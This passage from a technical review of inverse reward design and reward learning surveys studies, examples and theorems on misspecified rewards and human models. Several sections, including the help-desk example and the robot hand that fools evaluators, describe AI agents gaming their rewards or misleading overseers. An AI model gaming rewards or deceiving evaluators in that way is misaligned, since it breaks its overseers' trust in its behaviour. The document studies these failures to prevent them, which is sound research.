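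Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people in grid worlds and 60 people in a planning task for a robot arm near a person and a vase. Participants adjusted the reward weights with sliders until the robot reproduced a path that the experimenters showed them. Averaged over both studies, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all the environments, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Applying IRD to the single reward reduced its regret in the grid worlds, but the separate rewards still led to less regret.

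In follow-up studies with a wider range of grid worlds, the advantage was smaller, with 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. It was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains, and it disappeared when each contained only two or all five. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the time saved was not statistically significant. Participants also knew exactly which path they were aiming for, which a real designer may not.

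### What the designer never tested

An agent that is wrong about the training environment can draw confident conclusions from tests that never happened. Suppose Alice never tested lava, but the agent believes that her tests included a shortcut across lava that saved 3 units of reward, and that her robot took it. As before, let half of the rewards she could have written lead to each route, with β = 1. Under the agent's assumptions, she would have written a reward that leads across the lava only about once in 1,100 times if lava were truly worth −10, but 95% of the time if it were worth 0. The agent would therefore favour a value of 0 over −10 by a factor of about 1,000.

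One response is to let the agent choose the tests, so that it knows what they contained. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) starts with the designer's current reward and the IRD posterior. The agent searches a sample of simulated environments for the one where the designer's response should reduce its uncertainty the most. The designer sees how the robot behaves there and revises the reward, and the process repeats.

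He and Dragan had the agent choose the environments for designing the reward of a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. With simulated designers, this led to lower regret than choosing environments at random or choosing those with the most obstacles and cars nearby. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution then designed rewards over four rounds. Their cars committed the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the track, when the agent chose the environments. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, including a road with only two other vehicles where the current reward made the car crash.

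The method can propose only environments that its simulator can generate, so it will never propose one with lava if nobody has put lava in the simulator. He and Dragan acknowledge that a robot may still fail unexpectedly if deployment differs drastically from the environments available in development.

Even if we know every test the designer ran, some of the designer's preferences can remain unknown, because the finished reward shows only which behaviour was best. In an example from *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Alice adjusts a flight-booking assistant until it picks a $7 nonstop flight. The assistant never wrongly picks an overnight flight in training, so Alice forgets to specify that she would pay $3 extra to avoid one, and the assistant later buys a cheap overnight flight.

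The paper's remedy is to ask Alice to choose between specially selected rewards. One would lead the assistant to buy a $6 overnight flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but she chooses the second, so the assistant learns that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her. The assistant can learn far more from questions about second-best options than from a single final choice. With ten possible rewards, knowing the best one provides at most 3.3 bits of information, while knowing their complete order provides 21.8.

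The agent asks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about the answer minus the part due to noise in the designer's choices. A question can ask the designer to choose from a short list of rewards, or to set one or a few weights while the others stay fixed. The experimenters tested both kinds on flights with 20 features and on a ten-by-ten grid with 20 hot or cold objects. Even randomly chosen short lists led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary IRD after as few as five questions, and actively chosen lists lowered regret further.

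However, a program played the designer, and it answered using the same formula and the same β that the agent used to interpret its answers. The experiment therefore measures how fast the method learns if IRD's assumption is true. The method also can't determine the weight of a feature that is absent from training, so Alice's lava remains a problem.

### When the designer misjudges the agent

IRD also depends on what the designer expected the agent to do. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) imagine an agent that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state. The supervisor has mixed them up, so when she rewards pressing the switch she thinks is safe, the agent ends up in the unsafe state. Rewarding the other switch would work, but she would reject that reward as dangerous.

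Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there may be no single true reward that is right both in the environment the supervisor imagines and in the real one, and that this rules out methods like IRD. Their example supports a narrower conclusion, because it attaches the reward to the switches. If the supervisor could reward arrival at the safe state, the same reward would be right in both environments. IRD could then look for that reward by simulating the environment she imagined, but only if the agent knew what she imagined.

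Their own method replaces the true reward with a set of expectations, which are states that the agent should visit or avoid. It works in three steps:

1. In the environment as the designer imagines it, find the states that every optimal policy visits and those that no optimal policy visits. The former include all her goals, and the latter include everything she wants the agent to avoid.
2. In the actual environment, look for a policy that visits all the possible goals and none of the possibly forbidden states.
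3. If there is no such policy, ask the designer about the states that cause the conflict, remove those that don't matter to her, and try again.

The experimenters used five kinds of grid world, with up to 144 cells and simulated users. The method asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the grid, and took less than four minutes. A modified version of IRD violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. This is weak evidence about IRD itself, because the modified version skipped the inference over rewards and gave every possible goal a positive reward and every possibly forbidden state a negative one. It also couldn't ask questions. The experimenters gave the new method the user's mistaken beliefs about the environment, which an agent would have to learn in practice.

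A designer can also misjudge the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues confirmed in computational experiments that a designer can overfit a reward to one algorithm and its settings, so that the reward works less well with others. If IRD simulates a perfect planner, it may treat behaviour that the designer never saw as behaviour she approved. The agent therefore needs information about the algorithm she used as well as the environment.

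### When mistakes have a common cause

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer is simple and implicitly treats errors as independent. They planned to study systematic errors and to test people. Independence matters most when the agent combines several rewards. Suppose each of five rewards favours a wrong conclusion by a factor of 5. If the errors are independent, the combined factor is 5⁵, or 3,125. But if the designer made the same mistake five times, the last four rewards add no evidence and the factor should still be 5. Writing separate rewards for separate environments makes this problem worse, because the method assumes the rewards are related only through the true reward.

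*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence that designers repeat mistakes. It develops eight simple checks for flaws in a reward function and applies them to published rewards for self-driving cars, nearly all of which had flaws. If different research groups make similar errors, even rewards from different designers are not independent evidence.

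When sources of evidence about the reward conflict, the conflict is at least a sign that something is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a case in which Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. If an agent is confident in both sources and multiplies their likelihoods, every candidate reward fits one of them very badly, and the result may be meaningless. Their alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates some runs under the reward from one source and others under the reward from the other, in varying proportions, then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards that would explain each mixture. They prove that a noisily rational agent following any of the resulting rewards gets a true return at least as high as it would by following the worse of the two original rewards.

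The guarantee doesn't help when both original rewards are bad in the same way. If the two rewards agree about some aspect of behaviour, every reward the method produces agrees with them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because an agent that relies more on what its sources have in common is less protected against a mistake they share.

### When every candidate is wrong

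If none of the rewards an agent considers is close to the true one, more evidence can make the agent confident in a bad answer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* demonstrates this with a true reward that depends on products of features, so an overnight flight, for example, might be worse if it is also long. An agent that considered only weighted sums of features became nearly certain of its answer but had high regret in new environments. Risk-averse planning would offer little protection, because it relies on differences among the sampled rewards.

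The agent did much better when its set included the more complicated rewards, even though the designer answered questions only about weighted sums. A designer can therefore keep using simple rewards if the agent allows for a more complicated goal. He and Dragan's method also lets the designer add a feature later, though someone first has to notice that it is missing. The agent then measures the new feature in all the earlier environments and repeats its inference.

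### Repairing the reward

The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, from October 2025, doesn't need the designer to have done well in training. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) keeps the handwritten reward and adds a correction *g*, which a neural network learns from comparisons:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{spec}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, a person compares its runs with those of a reference policy, and the network updates *g*. The training objective adds two penalties to the usual logistic loss. If the original reward already ranked the two runs correctly, the first penalty keeps the correction small on both. If it ranked them wrongly, the second keeps the correction small on the run the person preferred, so the network mainly lowers the reward of the other run.

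The first help desk example from the discussion of reference policies shows why this direction matters. Its specified reward is 0 for a brief reply, 1 for a thorough reply and 2 for closing a ticket unread. Suppose a judge prefers a brief reply to an unread closure. Raising the reward for a brief reply above 2 would fit this preference, but the agent would then send only brief replies. Lowering the reward for an unread closure below 0 would also fit, and the thorough reply would then have the highest reward.

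The paper proves a regret bound for a version of PBRR that explores more widely. If the reference policy and the current policy are too similar to be informative, or if the data already rule one of them out, this version compares the two most informative policies that could still be optimal. When the transition probabilities are known, the total regret over *T* rounds is, with high probability, at most

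$$\tilde O\Big(C_1\big(\kappa\sqrt{\lambda}\,W+\kappa\sqrt d+BW\sqrt d\big)\sqrt{Td}\Big)$$

where *Õ* hides constants and logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the number of features, *W* and *B* limit the lengths of the true weight vector and the feature vectors, λ is a regularisation constant, and *C*₁ sets how readily the method keeps using the reference policy. Because the total grows with √*T*, a hundred times as many rounds allow only ten times as much regret, and the average per round is ten times smaller.

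The bound matches, up to constants, earlier bounds for learning from preferences, so it doesn't prove that starting from a handwritten reward saves comparisons. It holds only if the true return is linear in known features and people's answers follow the logistic model. The constant κ grows as answers become more predictable and therefore less informative, and it reaches about 22,000 when *BW* is 10.

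The experiments left out the wider exploration, so this bound does not cover them. A second theorem shows that, without that exploration, the agent's policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing between rounds. But the theorem assumes noiseless preferences based on how far each run falls short of optimal decisions, while the experiments used noisy preferences based on total reward.

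The experimenters tested PBRR on pandemic policy, glucose control, traffic and tomato watering, with three training runs for each. PBRR eventually did better than the reference policy in all four. In all but traffic, it beat every competing method, including those that learned a reward from scratch, by a statistically significant margin in at least one round of comparisons. After the first round, no competing method significantly outperformed it. PBRR also worked with a randomly initialised reference policy, which helps designers who have no acceptable behaviour to start from.

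A program supplied all the preferences by comparing true returns over complete runs. In the glucose task, a run lasts 5,760 steps, so a person would find it hard to compare two runs reliably. Longer training on the repaired glucose reward eventually lowered the true return again, so the repair had not removed every exploitable error.

### Unseen lava and unseen gold

Suppose an unfamiliar terrain is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, and going around it is worth 0. A risk-averse IRD agent always goes around, which avoids the possible loss but also gives up the possible gain. An agent that maximises the average reward is indifferent between the two routes. If the agent can ask the designer first, it crosses only when the terrain is good and gains 5 on average, so asking is worthwhile whenever it reduces the reward by less than 5.

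An agent can't ask about everything, however. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that it start on plans with large effects but pause before any action that would stop it from pursuing another plausible reward later. This would let a household robot do most of its work without interruption. But the robot has to predict which actions are irreversible, and that is hardest in unfamiliar situations. For example, a robot that has never encountered lava might not know that it can't drive back out.

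### Scaling up

IRD is hard to use on larger problems mainly because it requires planning for every reward in its integral. *Active Inverse Reward Design* reduces this computation by calculating the behaviour for a small pool of rewards in advance. In He and Dragan's method, the number of planning problems in each round is proportional to the number of sampled rewards times the number of possible environments, a product of 100,000 if there are 1,000 of one and 100 of the other.

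Inverse reward design (IRD) requires solving many planning problems, which is feasible for a simulated car with a fast planner but not if each problem requires training a neural network. He and Dragan call combining IRD directly with reinforcement learning intractable, and leave open how to combine them more efficiently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect a similar problem with their method, which runs inverse reinforcement learning once for every reward it samples. Researchers on at least one project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley tried to scale up IRD and found it hard to get working.

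There are few attempts with large models. Published work from 2025 and 2026 that applies IRD itself to a language model is hard to find, although several papers pursue related ideas:

- *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that every reward model is imperfect and adjusts how strongly a system selects responses by their scores. This limits optimisation but does not infer what the designer meant.
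- *IR$^3$* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to detect and reduce reward hacking.
- *RHyVE* (2026) treats reward functions written by language models as hypotheses to verify before deployment.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) keeps IRD's idea that an agent should treat its reward as uncertain, but avoids IRD's computationally heavy inference. The agent gives a reward less weight when its value estimates disagree or when annotators do. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on grid worlds and simulated robots, with three simulated annotators and no language model. The method assumes that large errors come with large disagreement. Alice's original mistake might break this assumption, since several annotators who had never thought about lava could all give it the same score.

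Applying IRD to a chatbot would also require redefining the training environment. Alice could list the terrains in her tests, but a chatbot's developers look at only a small share of its responses, and they would have to record which ones influenced their choice of reward. The inference would then involve estimating how the chatbot would have behaved under many other rewards, each of which could take a separate training run.

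## How far off is a learned reward when the model of the person is wrong?

Inverse reward design relies on a model of how designers write rewards. Every method that learns a reward from people needs a model of how they behave, whether they give demonstrations, comparisons or ratings. No such model is exactly right, and a wrong one can do great harm. For example, if people judge clips by what they would lead to, an algorithm that assumes they judge only what happens in the clips can learn to treat means as ends. Ideally, a small error in the model would always lead to a small error in the learned reward.

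Suppose an algorithm watches people in the yard and assumes they are noisily rational with β = 1. This is correct, except that one time in a hundred they absent-mindedly take the route they did not intend. The algorithm knows every weight except the one on grass and sees enough trips to measure how often each person takes the dirt path.

| True weight on grass | Trips on the dirt path | Learned weight |
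|---|---|---|
| −6 | 82.3% | −5.95 |
| −12 | 98.9% | −8.97 |
| −60 | 99.0% | −9.02 |

The slips barely matter if the true weight is −6. If it is −60, the learned weight is off by 51, because under the algorithm's model a person who hated grass that much would practically never cross the lawn. In this yard the error is harmless, since both weights favour the dirt path. But in the yard with ten dirt cells, a robot with the learned weight cuts across the lawn, for a regret of 48. (The 10% chance of a random answer in Christiano and colleagues' model of comparisons guards against this kind of mistake.)

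### When a small error stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for a general relationship between error in the model of the person and error in the learned reward. Their learner picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most likely under its model of the person. They measured the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's actual action probabilities and those the model assumes, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the learned and true parameters.

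The first result applies to any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model of the person and any set of demonstrations. There is always a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but whose true reward is far from the learned one. The squared error between the two rewards is more than half of the largest possible.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines which end of the range earns more. This person truly prefers numbers near 0 but has a fixation on a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the person rarely picks from it, so the assumed model is almost right. If the only recorded choice happens to be 1, the learner concludes that the person prefers high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to fall exactly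 on the recorded actions, and those actions have to be unrepresentative of the person's usual behaviour.

The second result is positive. Let θ\* be the true parameters, θ̃ the learned ones, π\* the person's policy and π̃ the assumed policy. Under two conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

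where the average on the right is over the states the person visits. The squared error is therefore at most proportional to the divergence.

The first condition is that only one reward fits the person's behaviour best. The second is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least *c*. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three grid that violates this natural-sounding condition, because going up from the centre is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

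In the yard, *c* depends on how extreme the weight on grass might be. For a noisily rational person whose weight lies between −6 and −3, *c* is about 0.14 and the factor 2/*c* is 14. If the weight might be as low as −12, *c* drops to 0.0005 and the factor rises to about 3,900. Even a mild, ordinary bias can invalidate the guarantee at such weights: the person who slips one time in a hundred violates the condition altogether, because their chance of crossing the lawn levels off at 1% however much worse grass becomes.

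Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two particular biases. If the person discounts the future by γ\* and the learner assumes γ̃, it is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions and *R*_max the largest reward. A similar bound covers people who misjudge where their actions lead. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500. For comparison, no policy with five actions can have a divergence of more than 1.6 from choosing at random. The formula shows that the divergence vanishes as the discount factors converge, but it gives no useful number here.

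In experiments on three small grids, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer waypoint worth 1, with lava along the way and a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated this chance, and others undervalued later rewards. In experiments on a spacecraft-landing game, simulated players misjudged the engines or had not finished learning the game. In every case, when the assumed model was close to the simulated person's behavior, the error in the learned reward was small.

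Ten real people then played a version of the landing game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before flying far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the players' pooled play, then gradually moved the learner's model from near-perfect play towards this policy. The learned reward steadily improved, with no sign that a slightly wrong model could produce a terrible reward.

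However, these tests favoured the learner because each had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. When a reward has many unknown values, far more rewards could explain the same behaviour.

### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise all three things the positive result relies on. They argue that many rewards usually fit the data equally well, that nobody has shown strong log-concavity to be typical, and that parameter distance is a poor guide to behaviour because of the problems with scale and sign described earlier. They measure the error with a STARC metric instead.

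They describe a model of a person as a function that turns a reward into a policy. Let *g* be the person's real function and *f* the one the learner assumes. The learner observes *g*(*R*\*), where *R*\* is the true reward, and finds some reward *R* with *f*(*R*) = *g*(*R*\*). The assumed model *f* is ε-robust to misspecification with *g* if four conditions hold:

- Whenever *f*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂), the distance between *R*₁ and *R*₂ is at most ε.
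- Whenever *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), the distance is also at most ε, so the learner would have done well if its model had been right.
- Every policy that *g* can produce is one that *f* can produce, so the learner never sees behaviour it considers impossible.
- *f* and *g* are different.

The first condition is the important one because it covers every reward the learner might settle on. EPIC can't serve as the distance here because it violates the second condition. Redistributing reward over next states doesn't change how a noisily rational person behaves, but it can put two rewards almost the maximum EPIC distance apart.

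The results for the noisily rational model combine this paper with Skalse and Abate's earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022):

| What the learner gets wrong | What it can still rely on |
|---|---|
| The value of β | The policy ordering is right |
| The exact probabilities, though the person takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes | The optimal policies are right |
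| The probabilities, by an arbitrarily small amount in any direction | No guarantee of a distance below 1 |
| The discount factor, however slightly | No guarantee of a distance below 0.5 |
| The transition probabilities, however slightly | No guarantee of a distance below 0.5 |

The maximum distance on this scale is 1, and a distance of 0.5 means the angle between the rewards is 60 degrees. A learner that assumes people behave perfectly has no guarantee under any of these errors.

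The third row seems to conflict with the second because of people who are nearly indifferent. Someone who takes the dirt path 50.1% of the time prefers it, while someone who takes it 49.9% of the time prefers the lawn, so almost identical behaviour can come from opposite rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a model tolerates small changes in behaviour if and only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous model meets this condition, and requiring all rewards to have the same overall size doesn't help, because shaping can make up most of that size.

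If β is 1, the two routes differ in reward by only 0.004, so the person loses little if the learner gets the preference backwards. But if the person chooses very erratically, with β = 0.001, the same behaviour implies a difference of 4. The learner can't tell these two people apart by watching them. Even with a perfect model of the person, it would need about a million observed trips to be reasonably sure which route they prefer.

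### A wrong discount factor, worked through

A courier can drive straight to a customer or go via a warehouse. The direct trip is worth 1 and each leg of the detour is worth 0. The courier's discount factor is 0.90, but the learner assumes it is 0.91.

| Reward | Direct trip | To the warehouse | Warehouse to customer | Advantage of direct trip, γ = 0.91 | Advantage of direct trip, γ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
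| True | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Learned | 1 | 182 | −200 | 1 | −1 |

The two rewards differ only by potential shaping for γ = 0.91, the learner's assumed discount factor. Under that assumption they predict the same behaviour, because 182 − 0.91 × 200 = 0, so the learner cannot use the data to reject the second reward. With the courier's real discount factor, however, the second reward makes the detour worth 182 − 180 = 2 and reverses the preference.

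Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem through redistribution, as in the example of the wetter yard. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in the probabilities for a single action in a single state is enough to cause it.

### How far do the worst cases matter?

These theorems need only one bad pair of rewards for each mistake, and the pair in the courier example is strange because its rewards must be larger the closer the two discount factors are. If the learner considered only rewards between −10 and 10, a discount error of 0.01 could shift the comparison between the courier's routes by at most 0.1. This is how Hong and colleagues could prove that a small discount error is harmless while Skalse and Abate proved that it can be disastrous. Hong and colleagues assume bounded rewards and a unique best fit, and the courier's second reward goes against the spirit of both assumptions.

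Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of their negative results. A learner that searches for simple rewards may do well if the true reward is probably simple, even though strange counterexamples exist. But the restricted set has to contain the true reward, which nobody can check directly.

Small errors in the model of the person also matter for ordinary rewards when consequences are distant. A reward 100 steps away counts for 2.8 times as much with a discount factor of 0.99 as with 0.98. If a person declines such a reward, a learner that assumes the wrong factor may badly misjudge how much the person values it. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so errors of this size are realistic.

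*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more reassuring guarantee. If the person's behaviour in every environment fits a single reward close to the true one, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the person does, apart from the usual error from limited data. This covers people who are slightly mistaken about the goal or more erratic than the learner assumes. It may not cover a wrong discount factor, because the effect of that error depends on how delayed the rewards are in each environment.

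Most models also assume that people behave the same way throughout. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* drops this assumption and studies people who are still learning what to do, as Hong and colleagues' simulated players were. Skalse and Abate recommend using inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, inspecting the learned rewards, and combining demonstrations with other data. Their advice seems right for long-term decisions and unfamiliar environments, but the experiments give more reason to trust a learned reward on a short task much like the demonstrations.

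### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper pack beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both packs infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

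This mistake can reverse the inference. Suppose floods leave Carla two routes, one through three grass cells and one through five, and she takes the one through three. The robot doesn't know about the five-cell route and thinks she had two other options, one with a single grass cell and one with none. To the robot, she seems to have picked the grassiest route. If the weight per grass cell is either −1 or +1, with β = 1, her choice is about 7 times as likely under −1 as under +1, but the robot calculates that it is about 24 times as likely under +1 as under −1.

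Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grids with lava. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the person's real options, so a negative number means that the mistake helped:

| Did the person have the best option? | The robot's assumed options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some real ones missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Extra ones included | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
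| No | Extra ones included | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row because the mistake often left the robot's best policy unchanged. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst of which had a regret of nearly 25. In one case, the simulated person took the better of two very bad paths, and the robot concluded that she wanted to walk a long way through lava.

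Missing and extra options cancel out in the first two rows because swapping the robot's set of options with the person's turns one mistake into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if both mistakes are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set. In practice, one mistake may be more common than the other, since it is easy to overestimate what a shopper noticed.

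Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming too many options. If Carla's robot added the route with five grass cells to its list, it would still favour +1, but only by a factor of about 3. Inverse reward design has the same problem, because a designer who never thought of penalising grass did not reject the idea.

### Preferences and rationality cannot be separated by simplicity

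Learning the model of the person along with the reward could remedy a wrong model, but this requires more than behaviour and a preference for simple explanations, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

Suppose a person crossing the yard always takes the dirt path. She may dislike grass and choose well, love grass and choose as badly as possible, or have no preferences and follow a rule. We can extend all three explanations to predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation won't distinguish them. They are also about equally simple, since changing "maximise" to "minimise" and reversing the signs of the reward adds almost nothing to the description.

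Some assumption about people must therefore come from outside the data, such as that they usually do better than chance by their own standards. Hong and colleagues mention a 2019 attempt to learn people's biases from demonstrations of many similar tasks, which proved difficult without prior knowledge. They also cite evidence that a learner that knows a person's bias can infer the reward better from that person than from someone who behaves perfectly.

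### What evaluators believe they saw

People who rate an AI system's behaviour can be mistaken about what the system did. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. They describe each run ξ by features ω, such as "ball grasped". The evaluator receives an observation *o*, such as a video, and forms a belief about each feature:

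$$\text{value}(\xi)=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega,\qquad \text{score}(o)=\sum_\omega b_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

Here λ is how strongly each feature is really present, *b* is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and *R* is how much the evaluator values it. Suppose an evaluator scores four runs:

| What happened | What the evaluator believes | Score | Value inferred with the belief model |
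|---|---|---|---|
| Ball grasped | Ball grasped | 10 | 10 |
| Hand only in front of ball | Ball grasped | 10 | 0 |
| Ball grasped, vase broken in view | Ball grasped, vase broken | 4 | 4 |
| Ball grasped, vase broken out of view | Ball grasped | 10 | 4 |

A learner that took the scores at face value would treat a fake grasp as equal to a real one and a hidden breakage as harmless. A learner with the belief model infers that a grasp is worth 10 and a broken vase −6. It needs the third run to do this, because if the evaluator had never seen a vase break, the scores would fit any value for breaking one, just as Alice's tests fit any weight on lava. Lang and Forré prove that the scores determine the value of every possible run if each run's true features are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator believed in at some point.

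The theory assumes exact scores and a known belief model, but the belief model is also a model of a person and can be wrong. If the evaluator noticed that the hand had missed the ball but wanted to reward the attempt, the learner would credit the wrong feature. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true model can. They suggest building such models from large pretrained networks, but have not tested this.

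### Ratings or comparisons?

Some errors in human feedback cancel when a learner uses only the differences between ratings of answers to the same question. Suppose a rater gives two answers to an easy question 8 and 7, and gives two answers to a hard question 4 and 3, even though the second pair is just as good as the first. The ratings for the hard question are 4 points lower, but the difference between the two answers is 1 point for both questions.

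Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse this case. They assume that the average rating of response *a* to prompt *x* is

$$r(x,a)=f(x,a)+b(x)$$

where the learner can represent *f* but perhaps not the shift *b*. When the learner chooses among finitely many candidate functions, the error bound for fitting the ratings directly contains a term for this shift that more data doesn't remove. The bound for fitting differences between responses to the same prompt has no such term. Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which direct fitting very probably leads to some regret even with many prompts, while the chance that fitting differences leads to any regret shrinks exponentially.

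Neither method is always better when the learned reward is a weighted sum of features. If the shift is small and the sampled responses to each prompt rarely differ in true value, differences contain little information and the ratings themselves are more useful.

In a test with 1,000 prompts, Lee and colleagues used scores from three existing reward models as the ratings. With at least 64 rated responses per training prompt, fitting differences lowered regret for all three. With 512 responses, regret was 10% to 24% lower.

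Reward models supplied the ratings, so the test didn't measure the errors people make. Subtraction removes only errors that affect every response to a prompt equally. If raters overvalue long answers, a longer answer will still be rated too high relative to a shorter one after subtraction.
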